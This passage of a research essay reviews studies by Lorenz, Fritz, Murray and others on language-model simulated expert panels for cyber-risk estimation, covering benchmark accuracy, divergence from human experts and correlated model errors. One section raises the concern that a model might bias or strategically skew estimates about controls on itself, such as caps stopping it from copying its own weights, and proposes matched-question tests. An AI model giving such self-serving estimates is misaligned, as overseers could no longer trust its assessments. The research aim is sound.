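Nobody can look up the true chance that a cyberattack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on numbers they could check. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Guessing the average of the other agents |
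|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlation between the estimates and the true results ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The BountyBench figures make the estimates look more accurate than they are, because agents there repair flaws far more often than they find them, and a panel that knew only this would do fairly well. Within each type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

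The estimates improved with more information. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations for Cybench and CyberGym were negative. When they included both, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the gain came from the agents' names, while a description of the benchmark alone made hardly any difference.

The panels therefore did well largely because the models already knew roughly how one AI system compares with another. No similar record exists for tamper-resistant casings or SL5 data centres, so a panel asked about those would lack the information that made these estimates accurate. The tests also used only one round, so they measured what the models know but not whether simulated discussion helps.

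The ranges were less reliable than the estimates. They contained the true value in 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals.

The models may have seen the answers in training, a concern Lorenz and Fritz address well. Two of the benchmarks came out after both models' training data ended. An early version of Cybench came out before then, so they asked each model to recall the Cybench results without any other information. The errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about three to four times the panels' errors. The panels also did nearly as well on results published after the training data ended as on earlier ones.

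That reply works for benchmark scores but not for expert opinion. A model trained on RAND's 2024 report and discussions of it may simply repeat that SL5 is not currently possible, so a simulated panel's agreement with RAND would add little evidence.

### Tests against human experts

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware workshop in which Murray and colleagues had found that two expert groups' estimates moved apart. The human groups' final estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were only 5.0 points from those of Group A, which thought AI would help criminals a lot, so they must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B's. The model's estimates were therefore closer to one side of a dispute among experts.

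In an earlier test, Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts also matched one of two human groups. They apparently matched the other group, because the researchers describe them as close to the more conservative humans and doubtful that solving hacking puzzles is good evidence about real attacks. If so, each side could cite a simulated panel that agrees with it.

The ransomware study allows a closer comparison. For probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker gets into a network, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because both panels started from the same baseline figures and a probability that is already high has little room to rise.

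Unlike probabilities, quantities have no fixed upper limit, and the simulated experts' estimates of them were up to 70 per cent lower than the human experts'. These differences compound because total risk is calculated by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. If the simulated estimates are half the human ones for three of these factors and equal for the fourth, the simulated total is an eighth of the human total. In the study, the human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

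Lorenz and Fritz also gave the same scenario to two other models, one of which erred in the opposite direction. The table shows the median answers for the most capable AI that the experts had to consider.

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

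Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attempted attacks a year from the human answers, 8,400 from GPT-5.1's, and 157,500 from Opus 4.1's. Both models had passed the benchmark tests with almost equal accuracy, so a reader could not have used those tests to decide which model to trust.

The human answers can't settle the matter either, because nobody has scored them against real attacks. Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They hope to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out attacks, which would be a much better test. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with humans only as supporting evidence. They put more weight on accuracy where the answers are known and on whether estimates respond to evidence. They are right that any reliable method must pass both tests, but a method that does can still be badly wrong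 about the number of attackers.

### Five roles, one model

The five simulated experts are much more alike than five people would be. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that answers from different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points per question, while answers from the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After one round of feedback, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points. Because one model plays all five roles, that agreement is not a consensus among five specialists.

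Playing an expert also doesn't give a model the expert's knowledge. A model told that it used to work in intelligence can imitate how such a person reasons, but it presumably hasn't read the same classified documents.

Using models from several companies helps only a little, because their errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula in the previous section, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1.3. Nine people with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent forecasters.

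Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right.

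*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Newer models could therefore give better advice individually without making a panel of models any more diverse.

Models sometimes disagree widely, as they did on the attacker numbers. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the gap between different models and by the spread of answers before any discussion. A wide gap is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but because the models share errors, agreement between them is only weak evidence that it is right.

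### Asking AI about safeguards on AI

When language models simulate an expert panel on AI security, they have a conflict of interest that they would not have on a topic like ice sheets. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raised the problem of "epistemic circularity", in which the tool that makes the estimate is closely related to the thing being assessed, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They warn that as models become more capable and more aware of how people evaluate them, their estimates could become biased or even strategic.

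The worry is greatest for measures that would restrain the models themselves. For example, a model asked whether a cap on outgoing data would stop it from copying its own weights could have a conflict of interest.

The studies above did not test for this kind of bias, and their results don't lean consistently in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated AI as less helpful to criminals than the human experts did, while Opus 4.1, from the same company, rated it as more helpful. But those questions were about criminals using AI, so the answers are weak evidence of how a model would judge controls on itself.

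Researchers could test for bias with matched questions. In one session, they would ask whether an output cap could protect a model's weights. In another, they would ask whether the same cap could protect a film archive of the same size from the same attacker. The answers should be nearly the same, so a consistent difference with no technical explanation would suggest bias.

Because human experts are so scarce, Jackson and colleagues don't think the problem rules out simulated ones. They call for more validation and for methods that combine automated estimates with human oversight. They add that policymakers may trust a human panel more even when a model forecasts equally well. That preference seems reasonable for a decision about restraining AI until someone runs tests like the one above.

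### Where a simulated panel helps

The best-supported use of language models is testing a questionnaire before people answer it. Experts in the ransomware study were told that 30 per cent of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000, then were asked for the average ransom. The human experts took this to mean the average among victims who pay. In each of Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels, four of the five experts took the arguably more literal reading, counting victims who pay nothing as zero, and started from about $165,000.

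The question's ambiguity was visible in the first round, when one GPT-5.1 expert answered $560,000 and the other four answered between $171,000 and $180,000. A trial run costing a few dollars could have exposed it before the human study began. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers stayed within 6 per cent of the human median.

The same example shows why organisers should read the first-round answers. In the Opus 4.1 panel, only one expert had interpreted the question as intended. After seeing the others' much lower answers, it wrote that it "should moderate downward" and cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000, so the discussion increased agreement but moved the panel further from the question's intended meaning.

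Simulated experts can probably also help find gaps in an argument. About 80 per cent of GPT-5.1's explanations included a technical limit on what AI could do for attackers, compared with 25 per cent of the human experts' explanations. The humans may have thought of the same limits but left them out, since their explanations were less than a third as long. Either way, a list of possible objections is useful to a panel that can judge them. The explanations are less useful for understanding the models' estimates, because both models' explanations included similar limits on the number of attackers, but their estimates were 27 and 175.

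Using a language model to update an earlier panel is promising but unproven. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of sea-level rise with GPT-5.1, then gave the model measurements made after the original experts had answered. Its estimates fell by 11 to 28 per cent. For the year 2300, under strong warming, the estimate fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres after the model was given at most six years of new data. Lorenz and Fritz show that the model's estimates respond to evidence, but they don't show or claim that the estimates change by the right amount.

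Organisers could show a simulated panel an old estimate for a security measure, along with recent evidence on how much AI agents speed up engineering, and ask which parts of the estimate no longer hold. A few human specialists could then re-estimate only those parts. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes a similar approach, in which small panels of senior experts work with AI support.

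The evidence does not support using a simulated panel to decide whether SL5 is achievable or whether a casing would withstand attack by a state laboratory. Murray and colleagues argue that models need only match human forecasters to be useful, because they are so much faster and cheaper. That is a good argument for using them to make routine estimates close to known figures. But nobody has shown that models match human forecasters on new kinds of protection, and running a simulated panel a thousand times would mostly repeat its errors.

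People on a combined panel should give their first estimates before they see anything from the models, to avoid anchoring. In the second round, the organisers could show them the models' arguments but not their figures. The organisers should also put the same short-term questions to the people and the models and score the answers, so that future organisers know how much to trust each.
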